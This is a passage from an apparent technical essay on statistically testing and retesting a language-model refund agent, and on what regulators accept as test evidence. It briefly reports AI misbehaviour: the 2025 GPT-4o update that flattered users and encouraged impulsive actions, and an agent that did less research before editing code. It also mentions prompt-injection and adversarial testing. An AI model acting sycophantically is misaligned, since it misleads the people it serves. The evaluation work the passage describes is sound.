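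Koopman expects robotaxis to depend on remote human assistants in novel situations for a long time, and the refund agent's handover tool serves the same purpose. He warns that the car first has to detect when it needs help, which is difficult because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar cases. If the refund agent accepts a customer's story about a promise, it will have no reason to hand the case to a person.

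### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

The two columns of the table differ in how many kinds of failure appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimator uses that number to estimate what share of failures belong to kinds not yet found. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while codebreaking in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953 as a way to estimate what share of animals belong to species that a survey has not yet found.

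Suppose testers draw 2,000 conversations from real use and sort the failures into kinds, and 12 kinds appear exactly once. Each of those 12 conversations contained a failure that none of the other 1,999 showed. So 12 conversations in 2,000 would have surprised a tester who had already read all the rest, and the chance that the next conversation brings a new kind of failure is about

12 / 2,000 = 0.6%

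At a million conversations a month, that is 6,000 failures of kinds that the tests never revealed.

The reasoning holds for any number of kinds. Let pᵢ be the probability that a conversation contains failure kind i. The chance that kind i appears exactly once in n conversations is n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen once, and dividing by n gives

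Σ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

The factor (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1) is the chance that kind i does not appear in n − 1 conversations, so the sum is the expected rate of failures of unseen kinds after n − 1 conversations. This is nearly the same as the rate after n. This result requires no assumption about how many kinds exist or how common each is.

In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, a billion miles would produce about 990 kinds seen exactly once. The estimator gives 990 unseen surprises per billion miles, or one per 1.01 million miles, which matches his figure. With 100 kinds, almost none would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be close to zero.

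Suppose the airline's 2,000 conversations contained 40 failures of 20 kinds, with 12 kinds seen once, five seen twice and three seen six times. The overall failure rate is about 2%, or 20,000 a month. If engineers repaired all 20 kinds perfectly, about 6,000 failures a month would remain, all of kinds not yet seen. An airline that needed fewer than 1,000 would know before starting the repairs that they would not be enough on their own. The estimate is rough, because the number of kinds seen once could easily have been 6 or 21 instead of 12, which would put failures of unseen kinds anywhere from 0.3% to 1% of conversations.

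The estimate also depends heavily on how testers define a kind of failure. If they treated each of the 40 failures as its own kind, the estimate would be 2%, and repairs would appear useless. If they used only the three failures the airline defined and saw each more than once, the estimate would be zero. The sensible rule is to count two failures as the same kind if one repair would remove both, though engineers may not know whether it would until they have tried it.

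The estimate shares its other assumptions with the zero-failure bound. The conversations must be independent draws from the operational profile. If 2,000 tests consist of 200 scenarios with ten wordings each, a fault tied to one scenario will tend to appear several times, and the estimate will be too low. Reviewers must also notice failures they were not looking for, so code that checks only for forbidden payments is not enough. The estimate does not measure severity, so the unseen 0.6% might be small misstatements or disclosures of passengers' travel plans. Like the bound, it does not cover attackers.

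Software testers use the method in fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) proposed this, treating each distinct program behavior, such as a path through the code, as a species. The number of paths seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs, estimates the chance that the next input will take a new path. When that chance is small, further fuzzing is unlikely to reveal a bug on an unexplored path. However, many fuzzers favor inputs that resemble earlier discoveries, which changes the input distribution during the run and biases the estimate. The evolutionary searches that find the most failures in language-model applications bias it in the same way.

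Developers of early statistical language models used the estimator to assign probabilities to word sequences absent from their training text. Kalai and Vempala used it in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) to relate a model's rate of invented facts to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. Few published studies seem to apply it to the failures of a deployed agent.

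Böhme's version could help the airline after a test with no failures, because the testers would count sequences of tool calls instead of kinds of failure. If 45 sequences appeared exactly once in 3,000 failure-free conversations, about 1.5% of real conversations would follow a sequence not seen in testing, and reviewers could write more scenarios that resemble the 45. The agent can still fail on a familiar sequence, for example by making the usual calls and then misstating the policy.

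## Model updates and varying output after the tests are done

Every figure from the airline's tests describes one system, with particular model weights, serving software, system prompt, tools and policy documents. Kalra and Paddock's mileage figures likewise assumed a single unchanged car, and Waymo's school-bus fault was introduced in a software release. After testing, the refund agent's output can still vary between runs even if nobody changes anything, and the model's supplier can change the model or the software around it.

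### Why the same input gives different output

The software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. A lower temperature setting makes it favor the most likely tokens, and at zero it always takes the most likely one. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe a support agent with refund tools. Given the same message, the agent may ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account in another and recommend a handover in a third.

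This variation usually persists on a shared server even at temperature zero, which should in theory remove it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the total. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.

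A provider processes many customers' requests together in a batch to use its chips efficiently. The size of the batch affects how the chip splits up long sums, and so the order in which it adds the numbers. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so the model may compute slightly different probabilities for the same message at noon and at midnight. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one is more probable.

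In September 2025 the lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab replaced the arithmetic routines with versions whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

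Published figures differ on how much this fix slows a model down. The lab timed a much smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, on one chip as it wrote 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version 55 and an improved one 42. The improved version therefore took 62% longer than the standard software and produced 38% fewer replies per second. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at "roughly 33%", which matches neither timing. The slowdown probably depends on the software, since the lab had made little effort to optimize its version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes another implementation that builds on the same work.

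An airline that rents its model can't install these routines. According to Didenko and colleagues, providers of hosted models currently offer no guarantee of identical output.

### What varying output does to the test evidence

Random output does not weaken the zero-failure bound, because the failure rate already averages over the agent's random choices. If 3,000 conversations from real use contain no failures, they support an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the failure rate, whether the agent always fails on a few inputs or occasionally fails on many.

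A claim that one input is safe needs much more evidence. If the agent correctly handles "Please refund the outbound flight only" once, the 95% upper limit on its chance of failing on that message is still 95%. Ten clean runs lower the limit to 26%, and about 3,000 lower it to 0.1%. Engineers who rerun a failed message once after a repair and see it pass have therefore learned little about how often it still fails.

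Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, distinguishes three things a user might need: identical text, the same result on each task, and stable averages. Estimating a failure rate requires only stable averages, which seem to change little with hardware. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For a small reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy across these combinations was 9.15 points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and 1.04 points on a set of 500 problems. If hardware changed which problems the model solved but not its expected accuracy, chance would produce a standard deviation of up to about 9 points on 30 problems and 2 points on 500, so the results look like noise around a steady average. The variation almost disappeared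 with 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits.

Changing the serving software can shift a model's average performance. Verma cites a survey that ran one reasoning model on five serving programs with the same weights, prompts and hardware. Its accuracy on school mathematics differed by up to 16.6 percentage points, and the success rate of messages designed to break a model's rules differed by 8.9 points. The usual test set for school mathematics has 1,319 problems, so chance alone would give the accuracy score a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points. Some of the differences came from default settings that engineers can correct.

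The tests should therefore run on the same service that customers will use, at the same temperature and at the hours when customers write. Suppose 10% of conversations depend on one decision that the agent gets wrong 20% of the time, so 2% of conversations fail in use. Tests at temperature zero would show no failures, because the agent would always take the likelier option, which is correct. If the agent got the decision wrong 60% of the time, 6% of conversations would fail in use and 10% would fail in the tests.

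### Changes that providers have made

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is an early comparison of model versions. On the same questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June version. The June version also wrapped its code in formatting marks more often, so less of it ran as written. A person reading the code would ignore the marks, but an airline's software that reads an agent's output could fail on a change like this.

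On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline tests before release generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

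OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it on April 28. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A similar shift could make the refund agent more willing to pay a customer who insists, and an airline that judged its beta test by customer satisfaction might see the scores rise.

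Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software that runs its Claude models:

- From August 5, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, after a routine change to how the company spread its traffic.
- From August 25, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.
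- Also from August 25, new code exposed a compiler fault that sometimes removed the likeliest next token from consideration. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic reports that the benchmarks, safety evaluations and small early deployments it used to check releases did not catch the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The faults also differed by platform. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

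Misrouting was also "sticky", so a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to return to it. This changes how many conversations a fault affects. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted independently, about 7.7% of ten-turn conversations would contain at least one misrouted request. If each conversation stayed on one server, 0.8% of conversations would be affected, but every turn in them would be misrouted.

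In March and April 2026, three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lowered its quality without changing the underlying models. On March 4, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. On March 26, Anthropic released a feature meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a bug repeated the clearing on every later turn. On April 16, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to make replies shorter, which hurt code quality, and removed it four days later.

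According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's checks missed these problems because staff were using different builds from customers, the clearing bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Meanwhile, a user, Stella Laurenzo, had analyzed 6,852 session files and found that the agent had started doing less research before editing code. The airline can look for similar changes in its conversation logs, for example by tracking how often the agent looks up the policy before it answers.

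The 2026 changes would not have affected an airline that rented a Claude model directly, because they were changes to Anthropic's own product. But the airline's engineers could easily make similar ones. If they added a line to the refund agent's system prompt asking for brief replies, the agent might leave out a condition of the policy.

### Version pinning

Providers often sell a model under two kinds of name. One always points to the latest release, and the other identifies a fixed version, usually by date. Version pinning means requesting the fixed version. It prevents a new release from replacing the tested model, but other things that affect the output can still change.

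| What can change | Does pinning prevent it? | What the airline can do |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | No | Estimate rates from many conversations |
| Server load and batch size | No | Test at the hours when customers write |
| Provider's serving software and filters | Usually not | Send regular test messages to detect changes |
| Model weights | Yes, until the provider retires the version | Retest before moving to a new version |
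| Airline's own prompt and settings | No | Record every change and retest |
| Booking data and policy documents | No | Save them with each test |

Anthropic's 2025 faults are the clearest example of the limits of pinning, since they degraded replies from models whose names stayed the same. Many providers also run separate filters that block messages or replies classified as harmful, and they can adjust these filters without releasing a new model. If a filter became stricter about mentions of suicide, a customer who explained a bereavement might get no reply, even though the model would have handled the request correctly.

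Pinning is also temporary, because providers retire old versions, often within a year or two. A customer who wants to keep the service then has to switch to another version. An airline that runs an open model on its own machines avoids forced retirement and can keep the serving software unchanged, but it has to maintain the model and software itself and do without the provider's improvements.

### Detecting that an endpoint has changed

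An endpoint is the address to which the airline's software sends its requests. The airline can check whether the system behind it has changed by sending the same test messages at intervals. Because the output can vary even when the system hasn't changed, the airline has to compare distributions of outputs. A single different token would prove a change only if the output were deterministic.

A permutation test can check, with few assumptions, whether a difference between replies from two periods is likely to be due to chance. The tester calculates the difference on some measure, such as the share of replies that request a refund. The tester then pools the replies and, thousands of times, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the difference. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

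Borderline messages, on which the agent's decision varies between runs, make good probes because they probably react most to a real change. They are also noisier. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that a token's probability shifts noticeably between runs if it lies between 0.1 and 0.9, but much less if it is close to 0 or 1. The tester therefore needs to measure this noise before launch, at different times of day. If the agent pays in 50% of runs of a borderline request and the rate rises to 60%, about 385 runs before the change and 385 after it give an 80% chance of detecting it.

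Checking every day at the 5% significance level would cause about 18 false alarms a year. Using the 0.1% level would reduce that to about one every three years, but each check would need about 840 runs per period.

The probes can detect a change much more easily than they can measure its effect on the failure rate. A model that pays more often on a borderline request may fail more or less often in ordinary conversations. Probes can also miss a fault that affects few requests. When 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, 100 probes had a 55% chance of including at least one misrouted request, and one strange reply in 100 would barely change any average.

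### What it costs to retest

Suppose the refund agent's failure rate is 0.1% and the airline wants to know whether a new version has doubled it. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates for the two versions and n the number of conversations tested on each. The difference between the measured rates has a variance of

(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of that, the true difference must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations. Solving for n gives

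n = 2.80² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

For 0.1% and 0.2%, this is 7.85 × 0.002995 / 0.001², or about 23,500 conversations per version.

| Old rate | New rate | Extra failures a month | Conversations per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 200 | 431,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2,000 | 7,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4,000 | 2,900 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 100 | 235,000 |

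Testing both versions for the doubling takes 47,000 conversations. At two minutes each, reading them would take staff about 1,570 hours, or nine months of work for one person. The airline can reduce this work by keeping each version's results as the baseline for the next. If it already knew the old rate precisely, it would need only about 9,900 conversations on the new version. But the old results have to come from the same mix of requests, so a baseline from February is a poor comparison for a version tested in August.

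Running both versions on the same inputs reduces the number of inputs needed to detect a change in the failure rate, because inputs on which both fail cancel out. Suppose the failure rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, and 90% of the old version's failures recur in the new one. Then 0.01% of inputs fail only on the old version and 0.11% only on the new one, and about 9,400 inputs are enough to detect the doubling. This works best for single replies from replayed conversations, since whole conversations soon diverge. Varying output also reduces the benefit, because even two runs of one version do not always fail on the same inputs.

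After launch, the airline can look for failures in live conversations. At a million conversations a month, a failure rate of 0.1% means about 33 failures a day. The airline would notice a rise to 67 within a day if the failures were wrongful payments, which code can check. It would notice a rise in false statements of policy much more slowly if staff read only a sample of conversations. It can limit the harm by moving 1% of customers to a new version first, but collecting 23,500 conversations would then take more than two months.

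### How much old evidence carries over

An airline with a clean record on the old version will want to count some of it towards the new one. Suppose the old version passed 30,000 conversations without a failure and the new one has passed 3,000. Ignoring the old tests gives an upper limit of one failure in 1,000, and counting them in full gives one in 11,000. A compromise is to give each old test a weight w between 0 and 1, so that the limit becomes

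3 / (n_new + w × n_old)

With w = 0.1 the limit is one in 2,000, and with w = 0.5 it is one in 6,000. Most of the improvement comes from the choice of w, and the clean results provide almost no evidence about what w should be. If the old version failed once in 30,000 conversations and the new one failed once in 3,000, the new one would still have a 37% chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

The provider's record of earlier updates is more relevant than a similar name or a better benchmark score, neither of which justifies a high weight. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, for example, the rate of extremist replies in ChatGPT rose almost sixfold. An airline that had seen changes of that size could multiply its old limit by six instead of choosing a weight. For 30,000 clean tests, this would give a limit of one in about 1,700. This still assumes that the next update will be no worse than the earlier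 ones.

After a model update, the test conversations remain more useful than their results. Once staff have worked out the right decision for a conversation, code can compare any later version's payment with it. A model judge can flag replies whose claims about the policy differ from those staff have already approved, so that people read only those replies. The airline can therefore run 30,000 conversations on the new version and read perhaps a few hundred. The approved answers stay valid until the policy changes. If engineers adjust the prompt until the agent passes these conversations, the airline needs new ones to get an unbiased estimate of the agent's performance.

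If the refund and lookup tools enforce their own rules, test results for their code remain valid for every later model until the code changes. The more of the policy the airline moves into code, the less it has to retest when the provider changes the model.

For the rest, the airline can decide before an update arrives which changes require which tests, as makers of medical devices can agree change-control plans with regulators. A new model version might require the full set of test conversations, and a one-line edit to the prompt a smaller set related to that line. The airline should also keep the old version ready. OpenAI took about 24 hours to fully withdraw its GPT-4o update. The airline can switch back only while the provider still offers the old model, so it needs to start testing a replacement well before the retirement date.

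## What regulators accept as test evidence

The airline can launch its refund agent in the United States without a regulator's approval. If the agent misleads a customer, the airline can be held liable afterwards, as Air Canada was. Medical device makers usually have to satisfy a regulator before they can sell anything, so medical regulators have had to think hardest about what evidence to require for a language-model product.

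Regulators' documents differ in legal force. A statute or regulation binds companies. Guidance explains how an agency reads the rules, and a company can usually satisfy those rules in another way. Agencies publish discussion papers to gather opinions, and these papers don't change the rules.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA has left open whether it would need new legal powers to do what the paper discusses.

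Regulators have traditionally evaluated software by testing it extensively on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. For generative devices, the FDA writes that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

Sampling can work even when the input space is large, but the FDA's conclusion is still reasonable because a manufacturer has no real-world use to sample from before launch.

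The FDA proposes to ask for more evidence when the risk is higher. It would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Independence ranges from giving general information, to directing the user to do something, to acting alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, gives some of the FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, whereas advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency room is high risk, although both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive.

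On these axes the refund agent would score high for independence, because it pays refunds without asking anyone, and low for harm.

### Benchmarks for the finished device

The FDA calls its approach competency-based and models it loosely on how doctors qualify. Examiners test a doctor's knowledge and judgment, watch her practice under supervision, and reassess her later, but they don't test her on every patient she might meet. For a device, the equivalent would be benchmarks, then clinical confirmation, then monitoring.

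A manufacturer would test the final product as users will receive it, not only the general-purpose foundation model underneath. For the refund agent, that would mean testing it with its system prompt, tools and policy search in place. The FDA lists ten elements that benchmarks might cover, and five of them correspond closely to the refund agent's problems.

| Element | What the tests would probe |
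|---|---|
| Keeping to the declared scope | Adversarial prompts, prompt injection, emotional manipulation, and drift out of scope over several turns. Refusing too much also counts as a failure |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrases, changes in the order of the input, long conversations |
| Performance across groups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, levels of literacy |
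| Recognizing emergencies | How quickly the device escalates, and whether it escalates too rarely or too often |
| Acting through tools | Planning within safe limits, noticing tool errors, and asking a person before any step that cannot be undone |

This list is good because it includes the rewordings and long conversations that a simple question-and-answer benchmark leaves out, and it penalizes an agent that passes scope tests by refusing everyone. The FDA would also base a chatbot's risk rating on how conversations could realistically develop, since a chat that begins with general information can end with an instruction.

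The paper sets no number of rewordings per question, so a manufacturer could use two or 50. The FDA also has not said how many conversations are enough or how to count rewordings that tend to pass or fail together. It does expect manufacturers to set their methods and pass marks in advance, and it warns that public benchmarks may be unrepresentative, too easy for current models, or contaminated, meaning the model saw the questions during training.

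The people who grade the answers would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. The FDA would expect the same of a language model used as a judge, which Innolitics takes to mean that such judges are acceptable if qualified. An independent judge can be inaccurate, so a manufacturer would still need to measure how many real failures its judge misses.

A benchmark score for a language model is evidence about a narrower range of situations than the same score would be for a person, unless the benchmark varies the wording and the conversation heavily. People who can diagnose a condition in one patient can usually recognize it when another patient describes it differently, so a passed exam is some evidence about a doctor's untested skills. Phi-4, by contrast, failed at least one rewording of more than half the mathematics problems it had solved.

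### Clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not show how a device will perform with real patients, so the FDA describes five ways of confirming their results, in increasing order of rigor and of exposure for patients:

- In retrospective evaluation, the device answers recorded inputs from real patients.
- In shadow deployment, it runs alongside normal care but its output does not affect anyone's treatment.
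- In standardized patient interactions, trained actors play the patients.
- In clinician adjudication, clinicians assess how the device handled real cases.
- In a prospective study, the manufacturer plans the study first and then collects the results, sometimes with patients assigned at random.

A manufacturer would not always need a prospective study. However, the first two methods have the same weakness as replayed refund chats, because the patient never reacts to what the device wrote. Actors do react, but they have no chest pain and nothing at stake. For a device that holds conversations, a study with real patients therefore adds evidence that the cheaper methods cannot provide.

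The FDA also has to decide what to compare the device with. Open-ended questions often have no single correct answer, so the agency suggests comparing it with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median practicing clinician. Digital Health Insights points out that human clinicians have no strict limit on errors, so there is no existing limit to use as a pass mark.

Suppose clinicians make the wrong decision in 5% of cases, and a manufacturer has to show that its device is at most two percentage points worse. Let p be the error rate and d the permitted difference. If the device is really as good as the clinicians, a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success needs this many cases for each:

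n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

For p = 5% and d = 2%, n is about 1,470. For a dangerous error that clinicians make once in 1,000 cases, with a permitted difference of one more in 1,000, n rises to about 12,300. The FDA asked commenters how to set sample sizes, and *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) calls this the main challenge in using these methods. The paper adds that the FDA does not discuss how manufacturers should write the design requirements that would determine pass marks. That point seems right, because a manufacturer has to define what counts as a wrong answer before it can measure an error rate.

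### Accepting more uncertainty in return for monitoring

The FDA is also considering whether to let some devices onto the market with less certainty about their benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors them closely afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the monitoring options as repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watching for a decline in performance.

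Innolitics strongly favors monitoring after launch. It argues that a premarket study measures one model version on one group of patients and costs money before the company has any revenue, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. The consultancy would profit from faster clearances, but its description of what premarket studies miss is accurate. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, appeared only after its cars were in service.

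Monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened to somebody. Suppose clinicians review a random share f of conversations and always recognize a failure. Each failure then has a chance f of being reviewed, so on average 1/f failures will have happened by the time they see the first one. If they review 3%, that is about 33 failures. The device's failure rate affects only how long this takes. At 10,000 conversations a month and one failure per 1,000, it would take a little over three months.

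Complaints from patients would shorten the wait, but only for failures that patients notice. Learning about a fault after thirty-three failures would be tolerable if they were wrongful refunds, but not if they were patients told to stay at home with a heart attack. Accepting failures in order to learn about a fault therefore makes most sense for devices on the low-harm side of the FDA's grid.

Lenz notes that the FDA's guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allows post-launch data to fill gaps in the evidence on effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option.

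### Model updates and predetermined change control plans

In a 2024 briefing for an advisory committee, the FDA noted that generative products may rely on models meant to change often. In the 2026 paper, it distinguishes the manufacturer's changes from those made by the foundation model's developer, and asks how a manufacturer should detect the developer's changes. Depending on the change, the manufacturer might only have to record it in its own quality system, or might need the FDA's authorization first.

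A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer make future changes to a device without applying again, provided its original application describes those changes and how it will test them. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a plan for a generative device should define how far the model's parameters may shift, provide for notices to users, and include monitoring across institutions and patient groups. The FDA issued its current guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, years before Congress authorized them.

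These plans suit changes that the manufacturer controls, such as an edit to the system prompt. A company that uses a supplier's model can't promise that the model's parameters will stay within a range, because it can't see or set them, but it can promise to rerun its tests whenever the supplier announces a new version. Detecting unannounced changes to the supplier's software requires regular testing, and Innolitics asked the FDA in 2024 whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough.

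Retesting a conversational device also costs more than retesting an image classifier. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* explains that the same images with known answers can be used to test every version of a classifier, but a new language model may reply differently, which changes what the user writes next. A major update may therefore require new conversations with people, at least for evidence that depends on how users react.

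The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, including commitments to give notice of updates. Device makers could then refer to these files in their applications. The agency recognizes that developers have limited incentive to disclose this information, and it asks what would make the files useful.

### The UpDoc clearance

The FDA has cleared at least one device that uses a language model. UpDoc's product received 510(k) clearance on December 23, 2025, under the number K253281. In a 510(k), a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The new device has to be as safe and effective as the predicate, so the manufacturer does not have to establish a failure rate for every conversation a patient could have.

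The clearance was narrow. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, used under a clinician's supervision. A deterministic protocol always gives the same result for the same facts, so testers can check it much as they would check a refund tool with the airline's rules built in. The language model still has to collect the facts correctly. If a patient says "fifteen" and the model records "fifty", the protocol will apply its rules to the wrong number.

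The device could be cleared through an existing route largely because the company moved the clinical decision out of the part that is hard to test. The clearance is therefore weak evidence that the FDA would accept a device whose language model decides on treatment itself. Innolitics makes the same distinction, writing that the agency had not cleared an autonomous "LLM physician".

Some later reports nevertheless stated that no generative AI device was on the US market. The discrepancy is mostly about what counts as one. A reporter might exclude UpDoc because its generative model doesn't make the medical judgment, or because clearance permits a company to sell a product but doesn't prove that anyone is using it. But the literal claim that the FDA has authorized no device with a generative model is wrong. In August 2026, MedTech Dive reported more carefully that the agency had authorized more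 than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of which do not incorporate generative AI.

### What commenters wanted

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. It drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported in November that the agency planned to develop a policy. That could take some time. Covington points out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance followed only years later.

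Business groups mostly wanted lighter or more predictable requirements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), accepted the two axes as a way to think about risk but opposed using them to decide which approval route a device must take. It worried that sharp boundaries on the grid would lead companies to design around the categories instead of the risks. It also asked the FDA not to assume that a product is riskier just because patients use it.

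The Chamber's main objection to the tests concerned the word "competency". It wanted the FDA to evaluate specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognizing when to escalate, under defined conditions of use. Evaluators would then report where the system is reliable and where it is not. This approach is closer to how engineers test a car inside its operational design domain, and it avoids suggesting that a good average score implies general ability. But it would miss failures outside the listed tasks unless testers also checked that the device stays in scope, as the FDA's list would have them do.

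AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has objected to heavier monitoring. In comments on an earlier FDA request, it opposed universal requirements for AI devices and argued that existing quality-system rules already provide robust ways to validate a design and monitor it after launch, MedTech Dive reported. Lenz notes that those rules require new verification when a design changes after release, but a generative device's performance may drift without any discrete change. AdvaMed also opposed a role for outside testing laboratories, saying they might not understand a product's context, according to RAPS. The FDA is now considering having independent third parties do some of the benchmarking.

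Other critics want stricter rules. The Progressive's *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), an opinion article, calls for a coordinated federal framework and a wider definition of medical devices to include AI tools able to process health data. It objects that many mental health chatbots reach the public as "wellness" products and escape the scrutiny patients would expect. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* confirms that the FDA has authority only over software functions that meet the legal definition of a device.

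The article cites a 2026 study in which a language model rated 52% of medical emergencies as less urgent than they were. The figure comes from a structured test, so it does not show how often patients receive such advice. But almost any mandatory test before launch would expose a fault this common, because a model that misjudges 52% of emergencies would have less than one chance in 1,000 of getting ten independent ones right. Which products must take a test is therefore at least as important as the quality of the test.

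Congress may change the FDA's powers in the meantime. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a discussion draft from Senator Bill Cassidy that would let the agency evaluate software changes on a rolling basis and would define which AI health products it oversees. The draft is open for comment until December 1.

### The UK's AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a program where it works through regulatory problems with companies before writing rules. Its 2026 reports cover intended purpose, tests for hallucinations (fluent but false output) and planned changes to a device. They record the program's findings and impose no requirements on manufacturers.

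The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* comes from a workshop on large language models. A device's intended purpose defines its scope and function, and the manufacturer gathers evidence for that purpose. The MHRA is concerned that an AI system may have capabilities beyond its validated scope, which raises the risk that people will use it for something nobody tested. Frequent updates also make it harder to keep the evidence current.

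The refund agent has the same problem when a customer asks it about a divorce.

### US banking guidance

In April 2026 US bank regulators issued new guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from relying on a faulty or misused model. The guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, so it gives no test standard to a bank with an agent like the airline's. The bank must still obey consumer-protection law and remains responsible for what its agent tells customers.

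The traditional approach would be hard to apply to a chat agent anyway. The regulators' 2011 guidance based validation on checking that a model's design is sound, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its outputs with what later happened. The comparison suits a model that predicts loan defaults, since the bank eventually learns who defaulted. When a chat agent explains a fee, no later event shows whether the explanation was right, so somebody has to read it.

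Excluding generative AI avoids forcing unsuitable tests on it, but each bank and each examiner must then decide what counts as adequate evidence.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its main testing duties, which cover high-risk systems, do not apply yet. They start in December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and later for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Refunds are not on the list, so the airline's main duty under the Act would be to tell customers they are talking to a machine.

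Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must test the system before launch against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must also withstand errors, inconsistencies and outsiders' attempts to exploit its weaknesses, for example with inputs designed to make the model fail.

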